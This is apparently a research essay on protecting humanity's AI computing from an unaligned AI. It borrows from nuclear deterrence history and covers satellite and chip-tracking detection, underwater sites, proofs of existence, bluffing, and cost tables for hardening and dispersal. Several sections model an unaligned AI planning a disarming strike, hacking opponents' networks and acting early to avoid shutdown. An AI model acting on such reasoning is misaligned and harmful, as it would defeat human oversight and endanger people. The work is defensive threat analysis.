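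According to an article from the Modern War Institute, a defender could deceive an attacker by inserting false images into a satellite feed, or by using underwater drones that adjust their noise to imitate a missile submarine.

Good decoys make the attacker's task much harder. Suppose ten submarines hide among 90 drones that sound exactly like them, and the attacker has enough weapons to destroy 50 of the 100 targets. Its chance of destroying all ten submarines is about one in 1,700. If it could tell the submarines from the drones, it could sink every submarine and have 40 weapons left over.

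Researchers have also found that tiny changes to an image can make a recognition program misclassify it. According to Fetter and Sankaran, changes that fool one program often fool others, and people can devise them without seeing inside the target program. Those experiments used much older and simpler systems than today's, so they may be weak evidence about a superhuman searcher.

The effect on peace is hard to predict. The Modern War Institute quoted Geist's warning that a world dominated by deception seems incompatible with strategic stability "as Westerners have typically conceived of it", although he found its consequences far from obvious. Attackers who doubt what they see may hold back, but they may also spy more aggressively and build more weapons. Deception could also fool the defender's own commanders.

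### Operation Spiderweb

In June 2025, in an operation known as Spider's Web, Ukraine attacked Russian strategic bombers on their airfields with drones it had smuggled deep into Russia. Moscow had long insisted that even a conventional attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* treats the operation as part of a wider failure of nuclear deterrence.

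The number of aircraft Russia lost is harder to judge, because the most dramatic claims came from Ukraine, which had good reason to exaggerate. Even a few losses would show that cheap weapons launched from nearby can reach expensive forces whose owner is watching for missiles from far away.

But Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, so this was not a disarming strike. The bombers were parked at known bases, so the operation is weak evidence about whether an attacker could find a hidden force. It does show that a threat to retaliate may fail when the attacker thinks the victim will not carry it out, or when the attacker is already fighting for its own survival.

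### What carries over to an unaligned AI?

The nuclear debate is mostly about states, so applying it to an unaligned AI is an inference. Its most useful idea here is that an attacker needs to know whether it has found all the reserves, not just where some of them are. An AI that would lose a great deal if its attack failed has a reason to wait while it is unsure.

Some of the restraints on governments would not apply to an unaligned AI. It would not have to convince a sceptical president or rewrite military doctrine, and it might not care how many people an attack killed. Ludvik pointed out that no past crisis between a small nuclear power and a great power able to disarm it ended in a disarming strike. He partly credited alliances and norms, which might not restrain an AI.

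Uncertainty would also restrain an AI less if it expected people to shut it down, because even poor odds of winning might then look better than waiting. One commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggested that an AI might accept losing 99% of its own side if the enemy lost everything, because the surviving 1% could restore the rest from backups. It might therefore worry far less about failing to find one reserve than a government would about failing to find one submarine.

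The argument about rehearsal is weaker for AI reserves than for submarines. An attacker can't buy a Russian missile submarine to practise on, but it could practise privately on the same kind of servers a reserve uses, and then on ordinary data centers. Breaking into nuclear command networks risks starting a war, but companies are hacked all the time, and most people would blame criminals for a break-in at a data center.

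Some things would remain hard to simulate. The attacker could not copy a machine whose design it did not know, and a test on one server would not show whether simultaneous attacks on fifty sites would work. The attacker would also have to guess how the keepers would react. Its simulations would be less reliable if the reserves were built from unusual parts and nobody stored their procedures on a networked computer.

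People with aligned AI would also have some of the advantages that *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* attributes to China. They could use their AI to search for their own reserves and then remove the clues it found. That would work best if their AI were nearly as capable as the attacker's. If it were years behind, a reserve that passed all their tests might still be obvious to the attacker. A reserve on land would also have no ocean to hide it, so its safety would depend on how well its keepers concealed its buildings, power use and purchases.

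Even a very capable attacker would struggle to know when it had found every reserve. Suppose one search, using satellite images, finds eight reserves. A second, using purchase records, finds nine, six of which were also in the first search. The attacker has now found eleven. If the two methods are independent and every reserve is equally easy to find, it can estimate the total as 8 × 9 / 6 = 12, so it is probably missing one. But the estimate leaves out any reserve that neither method can detect, so the attacker could find the twelfth and wrongly conclude that it had found them all.

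## How well can AI computing be hidden, and how much should an adversary know?

A reserve on land has to be hidden among ordinary buildings, and how well that works depends mostly on its size. A large AI campus is about as hard to hide as an airport, while a copy of the weights would fit in a coat pocket. A reserve that could do much after an attack would have to be somewhere between the two in size.

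### What a searcher sees

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a guide to the research group's public database of AI data centers, lists three features that distinguish a large data center from a warehouse or factory in satellite images: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation. A gigawatt campus uses about as much electricity as a million American homes, and companies take one to 3.6 years to reach that size, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). During construction, free satellite images show the land clearing and the new roofs.

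When Epoch's researchers read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned images of the county and noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings on it from an Amazon site in Indiana. Permit applications can also help locate data centers. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American owners normally need a permit for them, and the application may include the site's address and even blueprints. The consultancy SemiAnalysis sells similar tracking to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

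The number and size of the fans also indicate how much computing is inside. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch's researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), which almost exactly matched a permit. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one kind of cooler for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

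These clues get weaker as a site gets smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates the size below which each one stops being useful. It measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power draw | What is visible from outside | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | About 1 gigawatt | Years of construction, huge cooling plant, substation | Very little |
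| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers too big for the building | Hundreds of other data centers, plus smelters and paper mills |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Millions of mid-sized businesses |
| Stored drives | None | Nothing | Any locked cupboard |

The best clue to a hidden 10 MW data center is large cooling towers on a small building. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need large cooling towers, and only about 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have any cooling tower. Electricity records narrow the search less, because between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 MW (a 70% confidence interval, and probably an undercount), and many factories and cryptocurrency mines use just as much power around the clock.

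The evidence for a cut-off near 10 MW is thin. It comes from one program for spotting data centers in satellite images, which found every site above 10 MW in its test and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also thought that a country could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, which would use about 6 MW, if it already had the chips.

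Sensors can pick up vibration from fans and compressors, even when the machines are underground, but somebody has to place the sensors nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Network traffic is also a weak clue, because the chips in a training cluster mostly exchange data with each other inside the building.

A site small enough to hide easily can't run many copies of a large model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 10,000 of them could hold roughly 500 copies of a model as large as Kimi K3, while 100 could hold at most five. Splitting the 10,000 chips among a hundred small sites would make each site harder to see, but it would lose some efficiency and create a hundred sets of purchases and staff that somebody could notice.

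### Following the chips and the people

Scher and Thiergart recommended tracking chips from the factory instead of trying to find secret buildings. Most data centers contain no AI chips, and the chips come from very few companies. TSMC makes the processors, and only three firms supply the fast memory they need.

Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch's records to roughly estimate how many AI chips could be hidden. Of 20.2 million chips produced, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten thought investigators could probably trace many of these too, leaving something like a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on how large a hidden cluster could be.

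Knowing who owns a chip is easier than knowing where it is. In November 2025, Epoch AI, using mostly public sources, had located 13 large American sites that held about 15% of the world's AI computing. Epoch had set out to cover only some of the largest sites, so the other 85% was not necessarily hidden. By 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its coverage had roughly tripled to 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

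The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much AI computing a determined government could hide. In its 2026 scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to move their AI chips to data centers that the other side can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that investigators would locate about 98.5% of the chips, finding most in giant data centers and tracing the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

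In the group's more detailed estimate, a competent Chinese effort that started a year before the deal could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing (an 80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so that range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

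That would be an enormous reserve, but the estimate assumes a capable government with a year's head start, and members of the group disagreed about the modelling. It also covers only the diversion of the chips. The group thought, with less confidence, that investigators would very likely discover a project with around 500,000 H100-equivalents later on.

An adversary might discover hidden computing through the people who work on it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with an AI treaty, three of which depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and espionage. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that intelligence agencies first identify people likely to do forbidden research, then look for suspicious hiring and chip rentals.

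Suppose each person who knows about a reserve has a 1% chance per year of revealing it, through conscience, carelessness or bribery. With five people, there is a 22% chance of a leak within five years. With 20 people the chance is 63%, and with 200 a leak is practically certain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) expects people in secret AI projects to come forward partly because they may fear superintelligence themselves. The staff of a reserve meant to protect people from superintelligence would have less reason to come forward, although some might object to a secret force that the public could not oversee.

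### Would the sea help?

Submarines are hard to find, so a country might try to hide a data center on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a country could secretly train a leading model underwater with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The data center would need 150 to 200 MW of power and perhaps 75 to 100 sealed pods.

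Power and cooling looked manageable, but repairs did not. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging a part and cleaning it, which is hard to do on the seabed. Microsoft kept 864 servers underwater off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. They failed at about an eighth of the usual rate, but nobody could repair the ones that failed. The company ended the project in 2024.

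A working undersea site would be hard to spot. The sea would dilute the heat, so satellites would probably miss it except in shallow, calm water. An underwater microphone would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to hear it, and the hum of the site's transformers would be much like that of ships, wind farms or pumping stations. Construction would be much easier to spot, because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the heavy power cables required. Teague and colleagues concluded that a country trying to cheat would more likely build underground or inside an ordinary industrial building.

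Their repair problem is less serious for a small reserve. One fault can halt a training run that uses thousands of chips together, but a reserve running separate copies of a model would lose only one copy. The bigger drawback is that a pod can't move, and anyone who finds its cable to the shore can follow it or cut it.

### When the searcher is an AI

These studies are about governments trying to catch other governments cheating. A government may be satisfied if it can rule out a large training run, whereas an unaligned AI planning a disarming attack would have to find even small reserves, which favours the people hiding them. A government can also refuse entry to foreign inspectors and aircraft.

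But an unaligned AI may already be inside its opponents' computers. If it could read the purchase orders, payroll, building plans and maintenance schedules, it would not need to infer a site from its cooling towers. It might also be able to read what officials asked their own AI about where to put the reserve.

It could also follow up far more leads. Scher and Thiergart warned that verification methods designed today might fail once a state's top-priority operations involved something like 100,000 AIs as good as human experts. Those AIs could also search for reserves. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide above 0.1 MW, so there would be at least three expert-level investigators for each one.

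Weak clues, such as a delivery date or a gap in somebody's employment history, add up quickly. If a searcher starts with 30,000 candidates and each independent clue rules out half of those remaining, ten clues leave about 29 and fifteen leave one. Real clues overlap and mislead, so the search would take more than fifteen, but an AI could gather thousands.

Old records make a reserve harder to hide. Satellites photograph construction sites even when no one is looking for a reserve, and companies keep the pictures. A reserve that everyone overlooked in 2026 might be obvious in the same pictures to a better AI in 2030, so its owners have to hide it from future AIs as well as current searchers.

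Iran gave a much simpler demonstration of lost secrecy on 3 April 2026, when its Revolutionary Guard threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion data center project in Abu Dhabi in which OpenAI is a partner. The threat applied if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). eWeek's *Iran Threatens 'Annihilation' of OpenAI’s $30B Stargate Data Center in Abu Dhabi* (2026) describes the Guard's video, which begins with what looks like empty desert on Google Maps and then cuts to the campus. In a caption, the Guard boasted that nothing stayed hidden from Iran, even if Google hid it.

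The video also included a map. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), two people familiar with the project later confirmed the location, which the public had not known before and which is near an air base that hosts American troops.

Finding a building site designed for a gigawatt of computing doesn't take superhuman intelligence, so the episode reveals little about how well small reserves could be hidden. It does show that being missing from a public map is weak protection. Iran announced its discovery to frighten people, but an AI preparing a surprise attack would keep quiet, and the owners would go on believing that their site was secret.

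### Why a secret reserve deters nobody

An attacker can be deterred only by a force it thinks might exist. Tan's formula for the prize that would justify an attack depends on what the attacker believes, so it shows how much secrecy can weaken deterrence. As before, suppose the attacker loses 1 unit by attacking and another 100 if the reserve retaliates, and that the reserve has a 90% chance of surviving and retaliating.

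An attacker that is certain the reserve exists needs a prize of 910. If it thinks the chance is 50%, it needs about 84, and at 10% it needs 11. If it has never heard of the reserve, it needs only 1, the same as if people had never built it.

The Soviet Union made roughly this mistake in the 1980s with Perimeter, a system for relaying the order to retaliate if an attack had killed the country's leaders. The Soviets did not announce the system, and the American public learned of it only in 1993. Perimeter may still have made war less likely by reassuring Soviet leaders that they could wait before responding to a warning. A secret AI reserve could reassure its owners in the same way, but it would not deter an attacker.

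Nuclear powers usually solve the problem by revealing the force but not its position, which strategists call location uncertainty. Britain has four missile submarines and says at least one has been on patrol at all times since 1969. It has announced a ceiling of 260 warheads but does not publish the patrol routes. The United States and Russia went further under the New START treaty, regularly exchanging figures on their missiles, bombers and deployed warheads until Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in 2026.

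Rivals can check these statements for themselves. They can watch a submarine being built in a known shipyard, count its missile tubes from space, and watch it launch an unarmed missile in a test. The submarine then dives and leaves, so these observations soon stop revealing where it is, whereas a data center has to stay where it was demonstrated.

### Could a reserve prove that it exists?

No one appears to have designed such a proof for AI, but there are a few possibilities. The closest equivalent to watching the shipyard is tracking chip records. If they showed that 50,000 chips had left the factory and never reached a known data center, an attacker would have reason to suspect a reserve. But the chips could also be broken, smuggled or in use by someone else, and the delivery records might lead the attacker to them.

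The owners could instead prove that they have computing power by solving a puzzle. Suppose a neutral party publishes a random number each morning, and the reserve uses it to start a calculation that would keep 1,000 chips busy for a day. A correct answer the next morning shows that somebody has at least 1,000 chips. But sending the answer electronically might reveal where it came from. If a courier carries it and the deadline is ten days, the answer shows only that somebody has at least 100 chips, because 100 chips could finish the calculation in that time. The owners could also cheat by running the calculation in an ordinary data center that the attacker would destroy first.

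Another approach is to let the adversary check a sample. The owners could publish an encrypted list of 20 sites, with no way to change the list later, and reveal any four the adversary picked. If ten of the sites were fictitious, there would be only about a 4% chance that all four were real. This is better evidence, but it would give up a fifth of the reserve. It would also let the adversary study four real sites and look for flaws they share with the other 16. The planners of America's MX missile shelters faced a related problem, since they had to let the Soviet Union count the missiles without learning which shelters held them.

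Trusted outsiders could visit the reserve and vouch for it. But more people could then leak its location, and an unaligned AI might not believe the visitors.

An AI that had broken into its opponents' networks might not need them to prove that the reserve was real, because it could read their budget and see for itself. But the same files might also contain the reserve's location. The owners could try to keep evidence that the reserve exists on ordinary networks and everything about its location off them, but they would have to do this without ever making a mistake.

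The owners should also be careful about revealing how many sites there are. In the earlier example, an attacker found 11 reserves and estimated that there were 12. If the owners had announced exactly 12, the attacker would know it had found them all after finding one more, but if they had convinced it that there were at least 12, it would never know whether more remained. A believable minimum, together with evidence that the reserves work, would probably deter better than an exact count. Deterrence gives the owners no such reason to reveal the design, suppliers or staff names.

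### Would bluffing work?

If an attacker fully believes a bluff, the bluff deters it as well as a real reserve would, and costs far less. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, when he had only a handful that could reach the United States. The boast worked for a few years, but it also frightened Americans into building many more missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs had exposed the bluff.

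Bluffs meant to deter an attack can also provoke one. Saddam Hussein told American interrogators that he had been vague about whether Iraq still had banned weapons because he wanted Iran to fear them. Iraq no longer had the weapons, but his vagueness helped persuade the United States that it did, and the Americans invaded in 2003.

An unaligned AI would probably be harder to fool than either rival was. A government that announced a fictional secret site would also have to invent its chip orders, electricity bills and staff, and keep them consistent with millions of genuine records. An exposed bluff would also cast doubt on any real reserves. Exaggerating the number of real sites is safer than inventing them from nothing, because an attacker that has already found two can't easily dismiss a claim that there are ten.

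Even if a bluff about a hidden reserve fooled the adversary, the few officials who knew the reserve did not exist would feel no safer waiting. In a crisis, they would still feel pressure to strike early, while colleagues who believed in the reserve urged them to be patient.

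## What would hardening and dispersal cost?

Bluffing about hidden reserves is cheap because nobody has to build anything. Real reserves need buildings, machines and staff, and helping them survive an attack costs extra, either for thick walls or for many scattered sites. The best records of these costs come from nuclear forces.

### What nuclear forces cost

In 1979 President Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would protect a new long-range missile, the MX, by hiding it. The Air Force would shuttle 200 missiles among 4,600 concrete shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah, with 23 shelters for each missile. *More-secure MX systems studied*, in The Christian Science Monitor, explained that a Soviet attack on the whole MX force would need to target every shelter, occupied or not. Each MX could carry ten warheads. The Soviets could destroy all ten with one or two of their own if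 they knew where the missile was, but with the shelters they would need at least 23.

GAO, which audits government programmes for Congress, estimated in 1981 that the United States would spend about $34 billion in 1978 dollars to develop and buy the system and run it until 2000. Consumer prices have risen roughly fivefold since 1978, so that is about $170 billion today, or $37 million for each shelter with its share of the missiles. GAO also warned that nobody could predict the final cost. If the Soviets built more warheads, the United States would need more missiles, more shelters or a missile defence, all at considerable expense.

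The alternatives were not obviously better. The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study for Congress, found five ways of basing the MX that looked feasible and offered a reasonable chance of survival. Each had at least one serious problem, such as high cost or major uncertainty, and none was likely to protect the missiles until near the end of the 1980s. President Ronald Reagan rejected the shelters in October 1981, and the Air Force eventually put 50 MX missiles into existing silos, whose locations the Soviets already knew.

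The United States is now paying to replace its 14 ageing missile submarines with 12 of the Columbia class. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2025) puts the total cost of developing and buying them at about $126.5 billion in 2025 dollars, or $10.5 billion each. According to an earlier edition, the first boat costs $15.2 billion and the second $9.3 billion, because the Navy charges most of the design work for the whole class to the first. Shephard Media's *US Navy budget seeks 34 ships on yesterday's industrial base* reports an average of $9.4 billion per boat in the 2027 budget request.

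The price may still rise. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that costs had gone up again and that the programme was close to a cost ceiling it can't exceed without a senior Pentagon official's approval. The first boat was at least 18 months late.

Almost all of this money pays for hiding the missiles rather than for the missiles themselves. The new submarines will at first carry refurbished missiles from the old ones, and the estimates exclude the cost of refurbishment. The Navy also needs to buy 12 submarines to keep 10 free of long overhauls. That works out at about $12.7 billion for each of the 10, and not all of those will be at sea on a given day.

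### The cost-exchange ratio

Whether protection is worth buying depends partly on how much the attacker must spend to overcome it. The cost-exchange ratio is the defender's cost of adding a target divided by the attacker's cost of destroying it. If an extra shelter costs $5 million and the extra warhead needed to destroy it costs $10 million, the ratio is 0.5, and the defender can keep building shelters for half of what the attacker spends on warheads. If the prices are reversed, the ratio is 2, and the attacker can keep up by spending half as much as the defender.

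Wohlstetter and Rowen thought an enemy could match any fixed number of nuclear bases with enough missiles, and could build more missiles if the defender built more bases. They wanted measures that would force the enemy to spend more than it could afford in this race, which they didn't expect clever basing to end.

A defender who is much richer than the attacker can keep going even when defense costs more than attack. In Christiano's example, people hold 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI holds 1%, so people could spend up to 99 times as much as the AI without running out first. Some of the cost ratios for AI are worse than 99 to one.

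Hardening can improve the ratio far more than adding bases does. In 1954 Wohlstetter and Hoffman priced an underground bomber shelter at about $567,000, or roughly $7 million today. They assumed that half of the Soviet missiles fired from 5,500 nautical miles away would land within three nautical miles of the target. The chance that one missile destroys a bomber is then

p = 1 − (1/2)^((R/C)²),

where R is the distance at which the explosion destroys the bomber and C is the three-mile error. The distances in this table are theirs, for a half-megaton warhead, and the other figures follow from the formula.

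| Protection | Distance at which the bomb destroys the aircraft | Chance that one missile destroys it | Missiles needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17,400 feet | 47% | 4 |
| The $567,000 shelter | 3,600 feet | 2.7% | 86 |
| A shelter that only a direct hit would destroy | 600 feet | 0.08% | about 3,100 |

An ordinary shelter forces the attacker to fire 82 more missiles at a single aircraft. In practice each missile would threaten a whole base, so the gain for the fleet is smaller but still very large. Spreading aircraft around a base without sheltering them cut losses by at most a third.

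Wohlstetter and Hoffman also made the comparison at a fixed budget, which is a fairer test. Every dollar for shelters came out of the money for bombers, so the protected force was smaller. Even so, more bombers survived. The advantage grew when they counted costs over ten years instead of three, because a shelter costs much less to maintain than a bomber.

This result doesn't hold if the missiles are more accurate. If half of them land within 300 feet of their target, one missile has a 94% chance of destroying even the strongest shelter in the table. The two authors also warned that a bomber crew able to drop a very large bomb precisely could defeat all the shelters they had tested. Concrete might still protect a data center well against small drones, whose explosives are weak, but it wouldn't do much against an accurate heavy weapon.

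An ordinary data center may cost far more to build than to disable. A soldier who toured a $2 billion site with Harris and Harris thought he could put it out of action for less than $20,000. Adding identical sites can widen the gap because of common-cause failure. The defender pays full price for each new copy, but an attacker can exploit the same weakness in all of them at almost no extra cost.

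### How many reserves would survive?

Suppose there are N sites, of which M hold real reserves and the rest are empty. The attacker knows where all the sites are but can't tell which are real, and it has enough weapons to hit K different sites, which it picks at random. Each weapon has a probability p of destroying its target. Any given reserve then has a K/N chance of being on the target list and a pK/N chance of being destroyed, so the expected number of survivors is

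M(1 − pK/N).

If ten of 100 sites hold reserves and an attacker fires 60 weapons, each with a 90% chance of working, the expected number of surviving reserves is 10 × (1 − 0.54), or 4.6.

To destroy every reserve, the attacker must have all ten among its 60 targets. The chance of that is 60/100 × 59/99 × 58/98 and so on, down to 51/91, or about 0.44%. The ten weapons aimed at the reserves must also all work, which happens 35% of the time. Multiplying the two gives about 0.15%, or one chance in 660.

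That apparent safety depends on assumptions that a capable attacker would try to break. The next table shows the effect of changing these assumptions one or two at a time.

| Change to the example | Expected survivors | Chance of losing every reserve |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.6 | 0.15% |
| The owners add 100 empty sites | 7.3 | about 1 in 850,000 |
| The attacker works out that 40 sites are empty | 1.0 | 35% |
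| All ten reserves have a 5% chance of sharing a fatal flaw | 4.4 | 5.1% |
| The same flaw, and 100 more empty sites | 6.9 | 5.0% |
| Two designs, five reserves of each, each design with its own 5% chance of a fatal flaw | 4.4 | 0.8% |

Knowing which 40 sites are empty helps an attacker as much as having 40 more weapons, since either lets it hit every site that might be occupied. The MX missile shelter plan had the same weakness, because most of the money would have been wasted if an attacker had found one reliable way to tell full shelters from empty ones.

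When sites could all share a flaw, adding 100 more barely reduces the risk of losing everything, while adding a second design cuts it by about five-sixths. Even with a further 1% chance of a flaw common to both designs, the risk would be 1.8%. An owner who has already built a few dozen sites should therefore probably spend the next dollar on a different design.

Adding sites, unlike adding variety, raises the expected number of survivors from 4.4 to 6.9. A reserve that has to fight after an attack may need all of them.

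The same example gives a rough test of whether hardening is worth the cost. If hardening adds 20% to the cost of a reserve, the owners can afford either ten hardened reserves or twelve ordinary ones, still among 100 sites. About 5.5 of the twelve ordinary reserves would survive. The ten hardened ones would have more survivors only if hardening cuts the chance that a hit destroys a reserve from 90% to below about 75%. Hardening could easily do that against drones, but the money would be wasted against a hacker.

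### What does it cost to protect a data center?

The first phase of the UAE's AI project, Stargate UAE, costs $30 billion for one gigawatt, or $30 million per megawatt. At that price the whole five-gigawatt project would cost $150 billion, somewhat more than the entire Columbia programme.

The project is also the clearest case so far of a government redesigning AI infrastructure to survive a war. The original plan was a single campus of 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. Officials began to reconsider soon after Iran started firing on its Gulf neighbours, and the project will now probably become a network of data centres across the country, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times that relied on six anonymous sources. Engineers may put some buildings underground, and officials are considering the mountains of the north and northeast for the most sensitive data, such as the military's.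 The redesign also includes interceptors and jammers against drones and missiles, and will probably include blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

Nobody has put a price on any of this. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the cost or the timetable, or how close the Emiratis were to a final plan. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said only that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review. The first phase will apparently go ahead at its current site with some added protection, so the Emiratis are dispersing the parts they have not yet built.

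The extra cost of going underground depends on how much of the total is spent on computers, because a chip costs the same inside a mountain as in a warehouse. If computers account for two-thirds of the $30 billion, and going underground doubled the cost of the rest (the building, power and cooling), the total would rise by a third, to $40 billion. Companies can save money by reusing existing underground spaces, and some data centers in the United States, China and Europe already occupy old mines, caves and Cold War bunkers. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a data center comes out as heat, so a buried site still needs cooling equipment on the surface or a supply of cold water, and an attacker can target those.

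Dispersal has a different cost, which is people. To keep one guard on duty day and night an employer needs about five guards. Suppose every site, whatever its size, has two guards and a technician on duty at all times. That takes 15 people, and at $150,000 each they cost $9 million over four years. This is how the bill changes as the owners divide ten megawatts of computing among more sites:

| Number of sites | Size of each | Equipment and buildings | Staff for four years | Total |
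|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 megawatts | $300 million | $9 million | $309 million |
| 10 | 1 megawatt | $300 million | $90 million | $390 million |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatt | $300 million | $900 million | $1.2 billion |

Going from one site to ten adds about a quarter to the cost. Going from ten to 100 triples the cost, and 1,500 people would then know about the reserve, which makes a leak practically certain. The owners could replace some guards with locks and cameras, but then they would depend on networked devices that an AI might hack. About ten sites seems a sensible compromise for a reserve of this size, although the best number depends on staff costs.

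### Running a model disperses better than training one

The table above assumes that ten megawatts split across 100 places can do as much as ten megawatts in one place. This is roughly true for running a finished model, but not for training a new one.

During training, thousands of chips work on the same model, and each keeps finding small changes to the weights. They have to combine those changes constantly so that they all keep working on the same version. Inside a data center they do this over links that carry 400 gigabits a second or more, which is at least 4,000 times faster than an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits a second. For a model with 160 billion parameters, a full set of changes at two bytes per parameter is 320 gigabytes, which takes about six seconds to send over a 400-gigabit link and about seven hours over the ordinary connection.

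Engineers can reduce this delay by letting each site train its own copy for a while before it exchanges changes with the others, and by compressing the changes about 150-fold, which cuts a seven-hour transfer to three minutes. But the copies drift apart between exchanges because each learns from different data, and averaging several good models doesn't always produce a good one. Rahman (2026) modelled these losses in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and found that about 80% of the computing was useful in a run across two sites, 37% across 34 sites and 15% across 625. For a large training run over 100-megabit links, Rahman estimated that scattering the hardware would cost about three times as much as keeping it together.

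Three times as much is a lot, but a government could pay it. The techniques are also improving, so the penalty may shrink.

Running a model needs much less communication. Each server answers requests using its own copy of the weights, so it doesn't need data from a server in another country. If several copies have to plan together, they can send each other text, and a thousand words take up only about six kilobytes. The size of a single copy limits how widely the hardware can be dispersed. The eight chips that AMD used to run Kimi K3 have to share data for every word they produce, so putting them in eight different towns would make the model too slow to be useful.

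People could therefore train their models at large ordinary sites in peacetime and send finished copies to the small ones. If an attack destroyed the large sites, people could still run these models at the small sites almost as well as before, but they would have trouble improving them. If 10% of their computing power survived at scattered sites with slow links, they could train models about as fast as with 3% at a single site. An attacker that kept its own large data centers would improve its models faster.

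### Idle chips and old chips

A reserve that stays out of everyday use earns nothing. Suppose the computers in a one-megawatt site cost $20 million and last five years. They lose $4 million in value each year whether or not they run. Running them at 70% of capacity, with electricity at $100 per megawatt-hour, adds only about $600,000 a year. A reserve that runs all the time, and can detect an attack, therefore costs only slightly more than one that is kept switched off.

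The larger loss is the work the machines could have been doing. A company would want to rent them out, and a government's own officials would ask why they were idle during a chip shortage. Renting out part of the reserve would cover some of the costs but would also connect the reserve to the outside world.

Falling behind is a more serious problem. Suppose a reserve starts with 10% of the world's AI computing and its owners never add to it. If the world total grows 2.5-fold a year, the reserve's share falls to 4% after one year and 1.6% after two.

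The 2.5 comes from Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) and describes growth in the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. A reserve's share depends on all the chips in place. The two would grow at the same rate if sales had grown steadily for many years, but in 2023 sales were growing roughly sixfold a year. When sales growth slows from sixfold to 2.5-fold, the total grows faster than sales for a while because the older chips add so little to it. Suppose sales grow sixfold each year until they reach one unit, then 2.5-fold a year. If nobody retires any chips, the total in place goes from 1.2 units to 3.7 and then to nearly 10, growing 3.1-fold in the first year and 2.7-fold in the second.

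A separate Epoch AI estimate does count all the chips sold to date, but it measures their capacity to run AI agents, which newer chips are especially good at. By that measure, total capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Epoch AI expects that pace to slow.

| Growth of the world total | Reserve's share after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| 3.1-fold, then 2.7-fold | 3.2% | 1.2% |
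| 4.6-fold a year | 2.2% | 0.5% |

In every row, a reserve that nobody refreshes loses more than four-fifths of its relative strength in two years. By contrast, the Navy expects to keep its Columbia-class submarines in service until 2084.

To keep a 10% share, the owners would have to buy a tenth of all new AI chips every year, on top of the initial purchase. The 96 large sites that Epoch AI tracks have a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's central estimate is that these sites hold about 46% of the world's AI computing. If that is right, and the rest uses power about as efficiently, the world total is about 43 gigawatts. The initial tenth would cost about $130 billion at the Stargate price, almost exactly what the United States is spending on twelve submarines. Epoch AI is unsure what share its sites cover, so the figure could plausibly be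 between $75 billion and $200 billion.

### A rough budget for one reserve

A single small reserve would cost far less. The budget below covers a one-megawatt site for four years. Judging by the largest American sites, one megawatt could power about 900 H100-equivalents, enough to run perhaps 45 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3. Apart from the Stargate price, the figures are guesses.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
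|---|---|---|
| Computers | Two-thirds of the Stargate price per megawatt | $20 million |
| Building, power and cooling | The other third | $10 million |
| Hardening | Doubles the cost of building, power and cooling | $10 million |
| Replacement computers | One new set after two years, at the same price | $20 million |
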